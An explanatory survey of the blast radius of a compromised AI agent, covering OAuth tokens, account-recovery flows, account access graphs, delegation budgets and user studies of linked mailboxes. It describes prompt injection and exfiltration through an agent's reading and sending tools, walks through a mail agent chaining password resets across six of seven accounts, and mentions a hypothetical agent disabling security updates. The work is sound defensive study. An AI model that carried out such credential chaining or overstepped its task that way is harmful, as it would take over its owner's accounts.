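# How far a compromised AI agent can reach through stored credentials and account recovery

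## What a compromised agent holds and what counts as its reach

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a mailbox, a web browser, a shell (a text window for running programs) or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). To be useful, an agent needs access to its owner's accounts, and each account opens to anyone who presents the right credential, or proof of identity. The owner gives the agent some credentials on purpose. The agent comes across others while working, because people and services leave passwords, keys and sign-in codes in mail, documents and files. An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its user. The damage that follows depends on what the agent has permission to do and on how the information it can read could be used elsewhere.

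Email is the clearest example of the problem. In *Agentic Email* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler described people who let agents read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others unsupervised. He called email "the nerve center of my life" and noted that many password resets pass through it. A compromised agent that can read the mailbox may therefore get into accounts unrelated to email, depending on what each service accepts as proof of identity.

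### What opens an account

A password is a secret that the user chooses and the service checks. It works until somebody changes it, which may never happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the sign-in rules for federal agencies. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids services from demanding a new password at fixed intervals and requires them to force a change only when there is evidence of compromise, so a password in a five-year-old email may well still work.

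An API key is a long string that a service issues to a program in place of a password. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe its weakness: possession is enough, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. Such a key often opens a whole account, and owners revoke keys by hand and irregularly. (Revocation means making a credential stop working; rotation also replaces it with a new one.)

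Security engineers call a secret of this sort a bearer secret. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition: any party that has a bearer token can use it in every way that any other holder can, without having to show how they got it.

OAuth lets a third-party application obtain "limited access" to a service on the owner's behalf without the owner's password (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, the agent's software requests access and the user approves the request on a consent screen. An authorization server then issues an access token, a string that represents this approval (the OAuth grant), and the software presents the token with each request. Scopes limit the grant to particular permissions, such as reading files or sending mail. The service should refuse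 any request outside the token's scope.

Scopes limit a compromised agent's reach, but only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending mail does not specify which recipients or task the user had in mind.

Access tokens tend to be short-lived; Jones and Hardt's sample token lasts an hour. But the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) warn that both kinds could remain valid long after the user has left the application.

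After a successful sign-in, a site gives the browser a session cookie, a random value that the browser returns with every request so that the user does not have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the cookie while it is valid can also skip the sign-in, including the second factor (the proof a service requires besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key), because the service does not check it again until the session expires.

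Device-bound sessions, which NIST describes as an emerging technology, protect against copying. The browser proves that it holds a secret instead of presenting it, and can keep that secret in protected storage. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, describes the OAuth counterpart, a token that a thief can't use without the key it is bound to. Both measures stop a thief on another machine but do little about an agent working inside the browser that the service trusts.

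Under NIST's rules, a one-time code sent to a phone must expire within ten minutes and work only once. These limits stop someone who finds the message a week later, but they do little to stop software that reads messages as they arrive. NIST also bars sending sign-in codes by email, but that ban does not bind commercial services, some of which email users a sign-in link and require no password.

### Single sign-on

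Single sign-on lets a user log in to many services through one account. When a user signs in to a shop with a mail provider's account, the shop sends them to the provider, where they sign in if necessary. The provider then returns them to the shop and sends it an assertion, a statement that it has authenticated this user. The shop relies on that assertion to open its own session, so the user never creates a password for the shop.

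The two sessions run separately from then on, so signing out at the provider does not end the session at the shop. NIST notes that when the shop's session expires, the provider may issue a new assertion without the user doing anything, if the provider's own session is still live. Someone who steals the provider session can therefore use it to reach every site that relies on that provider. An owner who discovers the theft and closes that session may still have to close the others one at a time.

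### Account recovery as a second way in

People forget passwords and lose phones, so services need a recovery flow, a procedure for restoring access. An honest user clicks "forgot password" and enters a username or email address. The service sends a message with a short code or a link, and the user enters the code or follows the link to choose a new password and get back into the account.

The use of a reset link shows only that somebody could read the message. A reset link is a bearer secret, and Saxe (2021), in the practitioner's guide *Account Recovery (v3)*, classes it as one, along with emailed codes and the recovery codes that users save in advance. Saxe compares these secrets to concert tickets, which admit whoever presents them. How far to trust such a secret depends on how it was delivered.

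Recovery is an alternative way to sign in, so Saxe concludes that it must "meet or exceed" the security of the normal way. Saxe gives the example of an online portal through which Saxe's family held shares. Saxe could never remember the password, but the portal's recovery procedure required just two facts, a mother-in-law's maiden name and a wife's date of birth. Every year Saxe answered the two questions, collected the tax forms and logged out without resetting the password, and the portal never notified the account holder. In practice, the password didn't protect the account, because any relative could answer the questions and sign in.

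A service that accepts either of two proofs of identity is only as secure as the weaker one. If an account requires a hardware key at sign-in but can be recovered through an emailed link, it is about as safe as the mailbox.

NIST's rules partly follow Saxe's principle. To recover an account that can use two factors, a user must enter two recovery codes obtained by different methods, enter one code and use a sign-in method that still works, or repeat the original identity check. An account with a single factor needs only one code. A code sent by email can remain valid for up to 24 hours, and one sent by text message for up to ten minutes. The rules set no comparable limit on the saved code that a user prints when joining, so NIST wants users to keep it offline.

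Under these rules, an agent that controls a mailbox can recover a password-only account, but it needs another accepted proof to recover a two-factor account. Saved recovery codes are such a proof, so a user who stores them in the same mailbox loses the extra protection.

NIST considers email too weak to carry a sign-in code, yet oddly it expressly exempts recovery codes from the ban. If anything makes this exception tolerable, it is the requirement to notify the account holder of every recovery. If the only address on file is the one that received the code, a notice must also go out by post. Commercial websites don't have to follow these rules, and "Measurements of account recovery on live websites" covers how many of them reset an account by email alone.

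### Direct and transitive reach

An agent's blast radius is everything that someone could read, change or take over by compromising it. The term appears in government guidance from May 2026, which ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to isolate agents from one another so that a failure stays small.

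It helps to divide the blast radius in two. Direct reach is the accounts and data that the agent's own permissions open. Transitive reach is the further accounts that open with what the agent, or someone behind it, finds inside the direct reach. The process can repeat, since a newly opened account may contain the proof for another. It stops at any account that demands something not yet found. (Researchers draw these dependencies as account access graphs, which the next section explains.)

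The joint guidance states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". This is right for direct reach, most of which an owner can see on the consent screen. It is at best half right for transitive reach, because the accounts a mailbox can reset depend on other companies' recovery settings and on what people happen to have emailed each other, which no consent screen lists.

An assistant that summarises its owner's mail every morning might hold a single OAuth grant, for reading one mailbox. It cannot send, delete or alter anything, so the possible damage would be zero if measured only by the files it could destroy.

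Suppose the same mailbox is the recovery address for a cloud storage account holding ten years of photographs, and the storage service resets passwords by email alone. Anyone who gets a reset link from that mailbox can choose a new password, lock the owner out and delete everything. The assistant still can't delete any files itself, but its ability to read the mailbox puts the whole archive at risk. Counting files would also miss other losses, such as a payroll account or a key that a colleague once sent. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a taxonomy of ways agents harm the people they work for, rightly puts leaked credentials and destroyed assets in separate categories, because a leaked credential may lead to no destruction or to destruction in places the agent never touched.

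A "read-only" limit therefore applies only to requests made with the agent's own token. It does not restrict what someone can do at another service with a password, link or code.

The limit still helps, because an agent that cannot delete mail cannot remove the notice that a password has changed, so the owner has a chance of catching the takeover early. The assistant's reading puts something at risk only if what it reads can leak.

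### Reading, sending and acting

An agent that can read but has no way to send may see a reset link and still be unable to do any harm with it. *Agentic Email* reports one such arrangement, in which the agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and writes its draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Fowler regarded this as a partial remedy that leaves the agent far less capable than one that can answer mail itself. The agent cannot send out the secrets it reads, but a person may still act on a misleading draft.

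A read-only agent becomes an exfiltrating agent if it has any channel to the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to content that a stranger may have written, and the ability to communicate externally. A mailbox supplies the first two by itself, since anyone can send mail to it. The missing write permission no longer protects the owner's other accounts, because the agent can pass what it reads to an outsider, who can then make the changes.

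Preventing an agent from sending data is much harder than it sounds. Willison counts any web request as a channel, even one that loads an image, as well as any link the agent shows its user to click. On this view, a mail reader that can look things up on the web can exfiltrate data, regardless of its mail permission. Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of authorization. The leak combines reading that the owner permitted with a tool that transmits, and either permission might pass a review by itself.

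Willison lists 14 products in which people demonstrated leaks of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Almost all the vendors responded promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. This is decent evidence that closing the channel works when one company controls the whole product. It is less reassuring for people who assemble an agent from tools they choose themselves, because no vendor sees the combination.

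An agent that can act in a browser or a shell can turn transitive reach into actual access without an outsider's help, by opening a link, filling in a form or running a program with a key it has found. Its direct reach is also larger. In a browser it covers every site where the owner is signed in, and in a shell it covers every file the owner's login can open, including those where other programs keep their tokens.

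OAuth scopes do little to limit an agent that controls a visual interface. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, South (2025) warns that such agents bypass the permission checks built into APIs. The site receives clicks from a signed-in browser. South adds that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, which also makes it hard to establish afterwards who did what.

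### How an agent turns, and how far the damage spreads

An agent can go wrong in three ways. The best known is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a message, page or file for an instruction and obeys it. Malicious software on the same machine can also read the agent's stored credentials or use the agent itself. *Agent Authenticator* reports that in the Nx incident of 2025, tampered software packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Finally, the agent may misjudge its task with no attacker involved. ASD's ACSC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that disables security updates because it was told to keep a system running.

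Prompt injection is the hardest of these to prevent because of how language models work. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Database engineers solved that problem by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it just predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack, and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

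How likely an agent is to be compromised and how far the damage then spreads are separate questions that need separate evidence. The likelihood depends on the model, the defences around it and how hard attackers try. The spread depends on permissions, recovery settings, token lifetimes and the speed of revocation, and hardly at all on which model the agent uses. For example, a filter that blocks nineteen injections in twenty does not reduce the damage from the twentieth, whereas moving account recovery out of the mailbox does, even though the agent remains just as easy to fool.

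To estimate impact, David C assumes the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is a sound starting point if one also asks what the attacker could open next with whatever those tools return. Likelihood and impact also largely need separate evidence. Fowler wrote in February 2026 that no major breach through agentic email had come to light, which was some evidence about how often attackers were trying or succeeding, but not about how many accounts a successful attack would open.

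## Graph models of reach from one account to the next

An analyst needs a map of what gives access to what to count the accounts that a successful attack would open. Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal version of this map, the account access graph, in *User account access graphs*. They argued that some weaknesses lie in the links between accounts, so checking each account separately will miss them. Some links are physical, since anyone who can open a letterbox can collect the credentials that arrive by post.

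### How the graph works

An account access graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are accounts, devices and credentials, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to open the second. The arrows are coloured to show whether an account with several incoming arrows needs all of those things or only some of them. Arrows of the same colour are needed together, and each colour is an alternative way to open the account.

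*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022), an interview study that uses the graphs, restates the formal definition of a graph as a triple (V, E, C) of nodes, arrows and colours, where each arrow has a start node, an end node and a colour. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024), a student project at the University of Edinburgh, adds that a colour has meaning only at the node where its arrows arrive, so a red arrow into a shop account is unrelated to a red arrow into a bank account.

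Hammann and colleagues give the example of a phone and a mail account. Unlocking the phone takes the phone and either a fingerprint or a PIN, so arrows of two colours lead into "unlocked phone", one colour for each method, and both colours include an arrow from the locked phone. The mail account opens with a password or with a recovery code sent by text message. This phone displays texts in full on its lock screen, so a thief who has the phone but not the PIN can read the code and get into the mail account. Someone who checked only the phone's lock or only the mail password would miss this problem.

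The same example has two nodes for the mail account, one for full control and one for an open session, in which a person can read mail but may have to enter the password again before changing security settings. The distinction also matters for agents, because permission to read mail does not include permission to change the mail password.

The reachable set is everything that someone can open from a given starting point. An analyst can compute it in rounds:

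1. Begin with the nodes that the person already holds.
2. Look at every node that is still closed, and open it if the person holds everything in at least one of its colours.
3. Repeat until a round opens nothing new.

R_0 is the starting set. R_(k+1) contains R_k and every node whose incoming arrows of at least one colour all start in R_k. The sets can only grow and the graph is finite, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are nodes. The order in which nodes are checked doesn't affect the final set, because in this model opening one account never closes another.

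### An audit of seven accounts

A hypothetical owner has seven accounts and wants to know what a compromised mail agent would put at risk. The owner keeps the code host's recovery codes in the file store.

| Account | What opens it | Round in which it opens, starting from the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Password | Start |
| Shop | Password, or a mail reset | 1 |
| File store | Password, or a mail reset | 1 |
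| Phone carrier | Password, or a mail reset | 1 |
| Chat | A sign-in link sent by mail | 1 |
| Code host | Password and app code, or mail and a recovery code | 2 |
| Bank | Password and card reader | Never |

Someone who can read the mail and request resets can get into four more accounts in the first round. One is the file store, which contains the recovery codes for the code host, so the second round adds the code host. That makes six accounts out of seven. A third round adds nothing, because the last account requires a card reader. The owner may well have considered the code host one of the safest accounts, since signing in normally takes two factors.

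If the owner prints the recovery codes and deletes the file, the code host account can no longer be reached, and the number of reachable accounts falls to five. If the file store requires a second factor that is not in the mail, the number falls to four whether or not the file of codes is still there, because the second factor protects everything in the file store. The file store has to require it during recovery as well as at sign-in, or a password reset will bypass it. A texted code would be a doubtful choice, since the phone carrier's account is among the four still reachable.

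The starting point matters most here. Someone who begins with the file store instead of the mail gets the recovery codes but can't use them, because the code host also requires proof of access to the mailbox. They reach one account, as does someone who begins with the shop.

So far the intruder could both read mail and use websites. An agent that can read mail but can't send messages or use websites reaches only one account, the mailbox. A graph for agents should therefore include abilities as well as credentials. The reset arrow into the shop becomes two arrows, from "can read the mail" and "can use the shop's website", drawn in the same colour because the reset needs both. An agent with a browser has both abilities. An agent that can only read mail and send out what it reads has just the first, but an outsider who receives its messages has the second, so together they reach six accounts.

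### Scoring the weakest way in

The reachable set depends on a particular starting point. To rate an account without assuming one, Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, score each way of signing in as low, medium or high. Passwords and PINs score low, texted codes and authenticator apps medium, and security keys and smart cards high. They then work through the graph with two rules:

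- Where an account needs all of several things, it takes the maximum of their scores, because an intruder has to get past the hardest one.
- Where any one of several things will do, it takes the minimum, because an intruder can choose the easiest.

The bank requires a password (low) and a card reader (high), so it scores high. At the code host, the normal sign-in requires a password (low) and an app code (medium), so it scores medium. Recovery requires access to the mail and codes from the file store. If both of those open with a password, recovery scores low. The code host account then scores low too, like the shop, because an attacker can use recovery instead of the owner's two-factor sign-in.

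The maximum rule is crude. A password and a PIN together score low, the same as a password alone, although an intruder has to find two secrets instead of one. The rule also treats the factors as separate obstacles even when the password and the authenticator app are on the same phone. For accounts outside their graph, such as a recovery mailbox at another provider, Büttner and Gruschka had no settings to inspect, so they assumed the worst score, low. This is cautious, but it underrates a mailbox protected by a hardware key.

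Removing a way into an account also makes it easier for the owner to get locked out. Büttner and Gruschka measure this risk separately, based on what the owner would need to have at hand. In their example, the owner can get into an account with memory plus either a tablet or a phone, or with the phone alone. Since the phone is sufficient, the expression reduces to "memory and tablet, or phone". Each item gets a value of one divided by the number of times it appears in the reduced expression. A combination takes the lowest value among its items, and the values of alternatives are added, which here gives min(1, 1) + 1 = 2. The owner can lose any one item and still get in, but losing two, such as the phone and the tablet, may lock them out. The same calculation applies when an owner moves recovery codes to paper, since the paper can be destroyed.

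Hammann and colleagues use another test, which compares recovery with the main sign-in. An account has a backdoor for a given attacker if that attacker can get in by using a recovery method, either the account's own or a connected account's, but not through main sign-ins alone. They define four attackers: one who obtains text messages, one who obtains passwords, one who obtains weak secrets such as the answers to security questions, and one who steals devices. A compromised mail agent could be added as a fifth. For an attacker who can read the mail that agent sees, the shop, the file store, the phone carrier and the code host all have backdoors. Chat is just as easy to get into, but it has no backdoor because its main sign-in is a mailed link. Counting backdoors would therefore miss chat, even though it is in the reachable set.

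The case study in *User account access graphs* analyzed one user's setup. The algorithms automatically detected significant weaknesses and suggested improvements. This shows that the method can find real problems, but measuring how common they are requires larger samples, which "Surveys and interviews on how people's accounts are linked" covers.

Someone also has to build the graph, and owners forget what they have signed up for. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building it from data users already have, including their mail archive and the exports that privacy laws entitle them to. The mail archive is a good source because services write to their customers, but this also means that an agent that reads the archive can learn which accounts exist. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) instead builds a dependency graph from what online services require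 for a reset.

### Access that changes over time

The original graph shows which things open which, but not who currently has them. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024), presented in September 2023, adds this information. Its graph is a triple (V, E, A). V is again the set of nodes, E gives the ways of getting from one node to another, with labels in place of colours, and A lists the people who have access to each node. This separates the accounts someone *has* access to from those they *could* access with what they hold. Cooper gives the example of an attacker who knows a phone's password but doesn't have the phone. The graph lists the attacker only at the password, and the phone stays locked.

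Eight operations change the graph, including creating an account, deleting one, gaining access and removing a way in. Small programs called tactics combine these operations. A tactic can run one step after another, fall back on a second step if the first fails, or check that a condition holds before going on. It can describe an attacker's technique or an owner's response. Cooper proved that the operations can build any such graph from nothing, so the language can express every setup the model allows. But Cooper also found that the published rules conflict with the worked case in the same paper on what happens when a step is impossible. Under the rules the program gets stuck, while in the worked case it moves on to the fallback. Two tools that resolved this differently could produce different results for the same tactic.

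The seven accounts show why state matters. Suppose the intruder has already opened six of them when the owner notices and locks the intruder out of the mail. If the owner recomputes the reachable set with the mail removed from the starting point, the set is empty. The graph with state still shows the intruder in the other five accounts until the owner closes each of them. It may also show that the owner has lost access to some of them, since a reset replaces the password the owner knew.

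Adding a condition for access can also reduce reach. An appendix to *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* looks at phones on which one PIN opens several other accounts. It lists Android makers whose phones let owners lock individual apps, so that someone who learns the phone's PIN needs another secret to open a locked app. On Xiaomi phones, however, all locked apps share one PIN, so an intruder who learns both PINs can open all of them.

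In *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, Radomirović (2025) calls each person's collection of accounts "unique, complex and constantly evolving", partly because companies add and withdraw ways of signing in. Büttner and Gruschka's January 2023 model of Google accounts went out of date that spring, when Google began to accept passkeys as an alternative to passwords.

### Blast radius when agents delegate

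Account access graphs start from what a person owns, while work on agents usually starts from what the agent has permission to do. In *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). This doesn't prevent computing a reachable set, because that calculation covers only which accounts could be opened and always finishes.

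*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines blast radius for agents that hand parts of a job to other agents. The chain of authorisation starts with a human, who authorises one agent, which may authorise a sub-agent, and so on. Each member of the chain has a budget for harm and a scope, which lists the permitted resources, actions and kinds of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. Administrators assign every resource r a score in advance, blast(r), between 0 and 1. By default, 40 percent of the score reflects how many people and systems the resource affects, 40 percent how hard the damage is to undo, and 20 percent how sensitive the data are. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72, sending external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

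The maximal blast radius of an agent is then the set of permitted resources whose score fits within its remaining budget:

BR_max = {permitted r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already consumed}

For example, an agent with permission for all five resources, a ceiling of 1.0 and 0.2 already used has 0.8 left. Its maximal blast radius contains everything except the database. The definition tests resources one at a time, so it includes both the customer record and external email, although using both would exceed the remaining 0.8. In this respect, the definition overestimates the agent's reach, which is the safer error.

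Muruaga's theorem is that the maximal blast radius never grows along the chain. The proof compares an agent with the sub-agent it authorises:

1. The sub-agent's permitted resources are the overlap between the agent's resources and those that the sub-agent's own role allows. The overlap cannot contain anything that the agent lacked.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the agent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits the amount already consumed and can only add to it, so its remaining budget is no larger either.
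4. Any resource that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. So every resource in the sub-agent's blast radius is also in the agent's.

The same argument applies at each further step, so the result follows by induction. The inheritance in step 3 is essential, because a sub-agent that started with no consumption might be able to reach a resource that its delegator no longer could. In the example, Muruaga's default rule cuts the ceiling to 70 percent at each step. The sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7 and inherits 0.2 of consumption, which leaves 0.5, enough for only the calendar entry and the team document. Muruaga states that this default makes the blast radius strictly smaller at every step. The ceiling does shrink each time, but the set of reachable resources may not. If every resource scored 0.14, for example, the sub-agent could still reach them all.

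The proof is correct, but it does not account for one resource giving access to others. Suppose that an agent has permission for a calendar, a team document and the mailbox of the seven-account owner, and authorises a sub-agent to use only the mailbox. By the definition, the blast radius falls from three resources to one. Yet someone who can read that mailbox and request resets can reach six accounts, five of which were on neither agent's list. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only permitted resources, but it does contradict the practical guarantee that Muruaga draws from it, that damage from a compromised sub-agent is "bounded by the scope and budget at that position".

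The sub-agent's transitive reach is still guaranteed to be no larger than its delegator's, as long as the sub-agent has no secret or ability that the delegator lacked. This is because starting the round-by-round calculation with fewer nodes can never open more of them. In the example, however, the sub-agent reaches the same six accounts as its delegator, so taking away the calendar and the document did not protect the shop or the code host.

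An administrator could partly repair the definition by counting the accounts reachable through the mailbox when scoring how many systems it affects. A low enough limit on that score would then prevent most sub-agents from accessing the mailbox. But the administrator would first need the owner's account access graph to count those accounts.

Muruaga's system has another defence that does address leaks. A gateway outside the model checks every tool call and refuses forbidden combinations within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results do not depend on whether the model was fooled. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the defence and in none with it.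 Attempts to change the bank password fell from 87.5 percent to zero. These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, leaving out a single pair let 39.9 percent of data thefts through.

The gateway also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. It tracks only one session at a time, so Muruaga lists attacks spread over several sessions as a remaining gap. Like a read-only limit, it doesn't stop anyone from using a leaked password on another company's website.

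### A graph of tools instead of accounts

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, take the possibility that one resource leads to another more seriously. Their graph has tools as its nodes. They study agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for offering tools to language models, where the usual practice is to give the agent every available tool. An arrow leads from one tool to another in either of two cases:

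- The first tool returns a type of data that the second requires as input.
- In trial runs with full access, a piece of text from the first tool's output repeatedly turned up in the second tool's input. This rule can catch a credential that one tool reveals and another accepts.

The blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from the tool where the compromise begins. High-risk tools are those that cause irreversible effects or let data out. PRISM looks for the set of tools that minimizes this share for the worst starting point while still letting the agent do its job.

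PRISM, a method from Luo and colleagues, finds out which tools a job needs by removing tools in a simulated environment and checking whether the agent still succeeds. One test agent had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, and had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used the terminal in 31 percent of runs, so a method that counted usage would have kept the terminal. But the agent succeeded almost as often without it, by reading copies of the logs in cloud storage. After PRISM removed the unnecessary tools, an attacker who planted instructions in a log could reach only one high-risk action, creating a bug report.

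The results cover 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks. Progent is a rival system in which people write privilege rules for each kind of task. Hops are the steps from tool to tool that an attacker needs to cover the whole blast radius.

| Access | Tools available per role | Tasks completed | Blast radius | Hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Progent | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% | 3.6 |
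| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% | 1.6 |

The number of hops fell from 7.9 to 1.6 because the attacker had less to reach, not because attacks became quicker. The small loss in completed tasks was not statistically significant, so on these benchmarks most of the extra access added risk without a clear benefit. However, all the environments were simulations, and Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied data, which may make their estimates of how much access an agent can do without too optimistic.

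The graph was also checked against what happened when agents ran, which matters more for the question of reach. In 200 random combinations of available tools and starting points, the graph contained 93.8 percent of the tools that agents actually reached, and it included 0.7 extra tools on average. Most of the extra tools came from data types that matched but made no sense together. The graph also missed seven cases. In each, a credential had passed from one tool to another in ordinary language, so the program that searched for repeated text did not detect it. These misses are worrying for mail agents because people often explain in a sentence how to get into something.

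PRISM's definition of blast radius overlooks the risk of read access. In two of the three benchmarks, the high-risk set consists of tools that write, send or execute. A mail assistant whose only tool reads messages therefore has a blast radius of zero, even if the mailbox can be used to reset many accounts. That score is justified only if nothing the assistant reads can leak, but Willison warns of leaks through displayed links, which don't require a tool.

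### What an arrow leaves out

All of these graphs assume that every arrow works, but some don't. Büttner and Gruschka note that Google may ask for different proof depending on the device and other circumstances of a sign-in, which their fixed graph cannot represent. An extra check might therefore stop an intruder who has a valid reset code. Their graph can also understate an intruder's reach, because it leaves out Apple's option to restore an account through customer service, which they found hard to model. The figure of six accounts out of seven assumes that the owner's list is complete and every reset goes through, so it is neither a prediction nor a true upper limit.

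The model would be more realistic if each step had a probability of success. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) do this for networks of computers in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*. They give each kind of connection a factor for how readily an intruder can move through it, and estimate the blast radius from those factors. If each step between the seven accounts had an 80 percent chance of success, an invented figure, the four accounts in the first round would add 3.2 to the expected total. The code host takes two steps to reach, so it would add 0.64 if the steps are independent. Including the mailbox itself, the expected total would be about 4.8 accounts instead of six.

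The 80 percent has to come from trying resets on live services or from records of real attacks, because a graph can't supply it. PRISM's tests show how much an attacker's reach in a graph can differ from measured results. With full access, the graph put every high-risk tool within an attacker's reach, but the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2 percent of 486 trials with planted instructions. With PRISM's restrictions, that figure fell to 6.1 percent.

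Graphs also leave out how long each step takes. The version with state records only the order in which accounts open. A texted code that expires in ten minutes and a password that has worked for five years each appear as a single arrow. The calculation gives six accounts whether the intruder needs a minute or a month, although an owner who checks their mail every evening would probably stop only the slow intruder.

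## Surveys and interviews on how people's accounts are linked

The seven accounts had a hypothetical owner and hypothetical recovery settings, but three groups of researchers have recorded the settings of real people. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and drew an account access graph for each. In *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?*, Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert (2021) had 23 students map which of their mailboxes could reset which others. Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 185 people about their Google or Apple accounts and used their own scoring method to rate the accounts' security and risk of lockout.

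| Study | Date | People | Recruitment | Source of the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammann and colleagues | February and March 2020 | 20, aged 19 to 40 | An online research platform and posters on two university campuses | Interviews of 60 to 90 minutes; people who were unsure looked at their account settings |
| Kraus and colleagues | Early 2020 | 23 students, aged 19 to 26, 12 of them in computer science | One university campus | Participants logged in to their mailboxes and copied out the settings |
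| Büttner and Gruschka | January 2023 | 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, aged 18 to 70 | Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research; about half lived in the US and half in Germany | Participants logged in and filled in an online form |

None of these samples is random, and the two from 2020 are mostly young people at universities. The studies are useful for details that a large poll would miss.

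### Loops, stars and dead ends

A mailbox usually has a recovery address, which is another mailbox that receives its reset links. If someone's main mailbox sends its reset links to an old one, whoever controls the old mailbox can take over the main one, but not the reverse. If each mailbox is the other's recovery address, they form a loop, and whoever controls one can take over the other. Any shop or storage account that resets through either mailbox is then also at risk. A loop also makes it harder for the owner to regain access, because the reset link for one mailbox goes to the other, which the intruder may also control.

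The 23 students in the study by Kraus and colleagues listed 138 mailboxes, about six each. Of these, 97 belonged to 27 separate chains of two to eight mailboxes, and the other 41 had no recovery link to another mailbox. Seven students had a loop, but Kraus and colleagues counted only five of these cases as a weakness, because a second factor protected the central mailbox in the other two. Even if the students had been a random sample, seven out of 23 would be compatible with a true share of about 15 to 50 percent, so it is reasonable to conclude little more than that loops are not rare.

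Hammann and colleagues also found nine loops, spread across seven of their 20 participants. In five of the nine, each item was enough to open the next without further proof. Three of those five were between mailboxes at two providers, where each mailbox could be used to recover the other. In the other two, a password manager held the password to a cloud account, and the cloud account gave access to the password manager.

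A single secret can make this kind of loop much safer. One participant kept passwords in an encrypted file in cloud storage, and the file included the password for the cloud storage itself. The file was fairly easy to get because several devices had open sessions with the cloud storage, but reading it required a master password that was not stored anywhere in the loop.

Another common pattern is a star, in which several mailboxes recover to one. Five of the students had one. A student whom Kraus and colleagues call Kendall had linked six mailboxes to a seventh and protected the seventh with a second factor. Kraus and colleagues found no weakness in this setup, which is fair if the intruder starts outside the accounts. However, an agent that Kendall had allowed to read the seventh mailbox would already be past the second factor. If someone compromised that agent and could also request resets,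 the other six mailboxes might be at risk.

The reverse is true of a simple chain in which the main mailbox recovers to an old one. Kraus and colleagues treat this as a problem, because people neglect old mailboxes. But people will mostly want an agent to handle the mailbox they use every day, and reading that one doesn't reveal reset links for the old one. (The main mailbox still receives reset links for shops and other services, which these maps of mailboxes leave out.)

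Email forwarding can send a password reset link to a mailbox that isn't listed as a recovery address. Kraus and colleagues found few forwarding links between accounts, and only one affected recovery.

Of the 27 chains, eight ended in a mailbox the student could no longer open, three in somebody else's mailbox, and four in one the student considered unimportant. None ended in a school or work account, although an administrator can often restore access to those in person.

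For agents that control a browser or a whole computer, devices matter more than mailboxes. Hammann and colleagues scored each item by how much it helped to open the others. A phone, computer or tablet scored highest in 14 of the 20 setups. Devices scored well because they held saved passwords and open sessions, so an agent running on one might not need a reset link. Each participant stayed signed in to between one and six accounts that could open others, such as mailboxes and accounts used for single sign-on.

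### What the owners knew

All 20 people Hammann and colleagues interviewed had an incomplete picture of their own setup and underestimated the importance of the accounts on which their others depended. One was surprised by how much was connected to a single email account. Another did not want anyone reading their email but was not very worried about it, because "there's nothing that I'm afraid they might read". This overlooks the reset links for other accounts that an intruder could request and read in that inbox.

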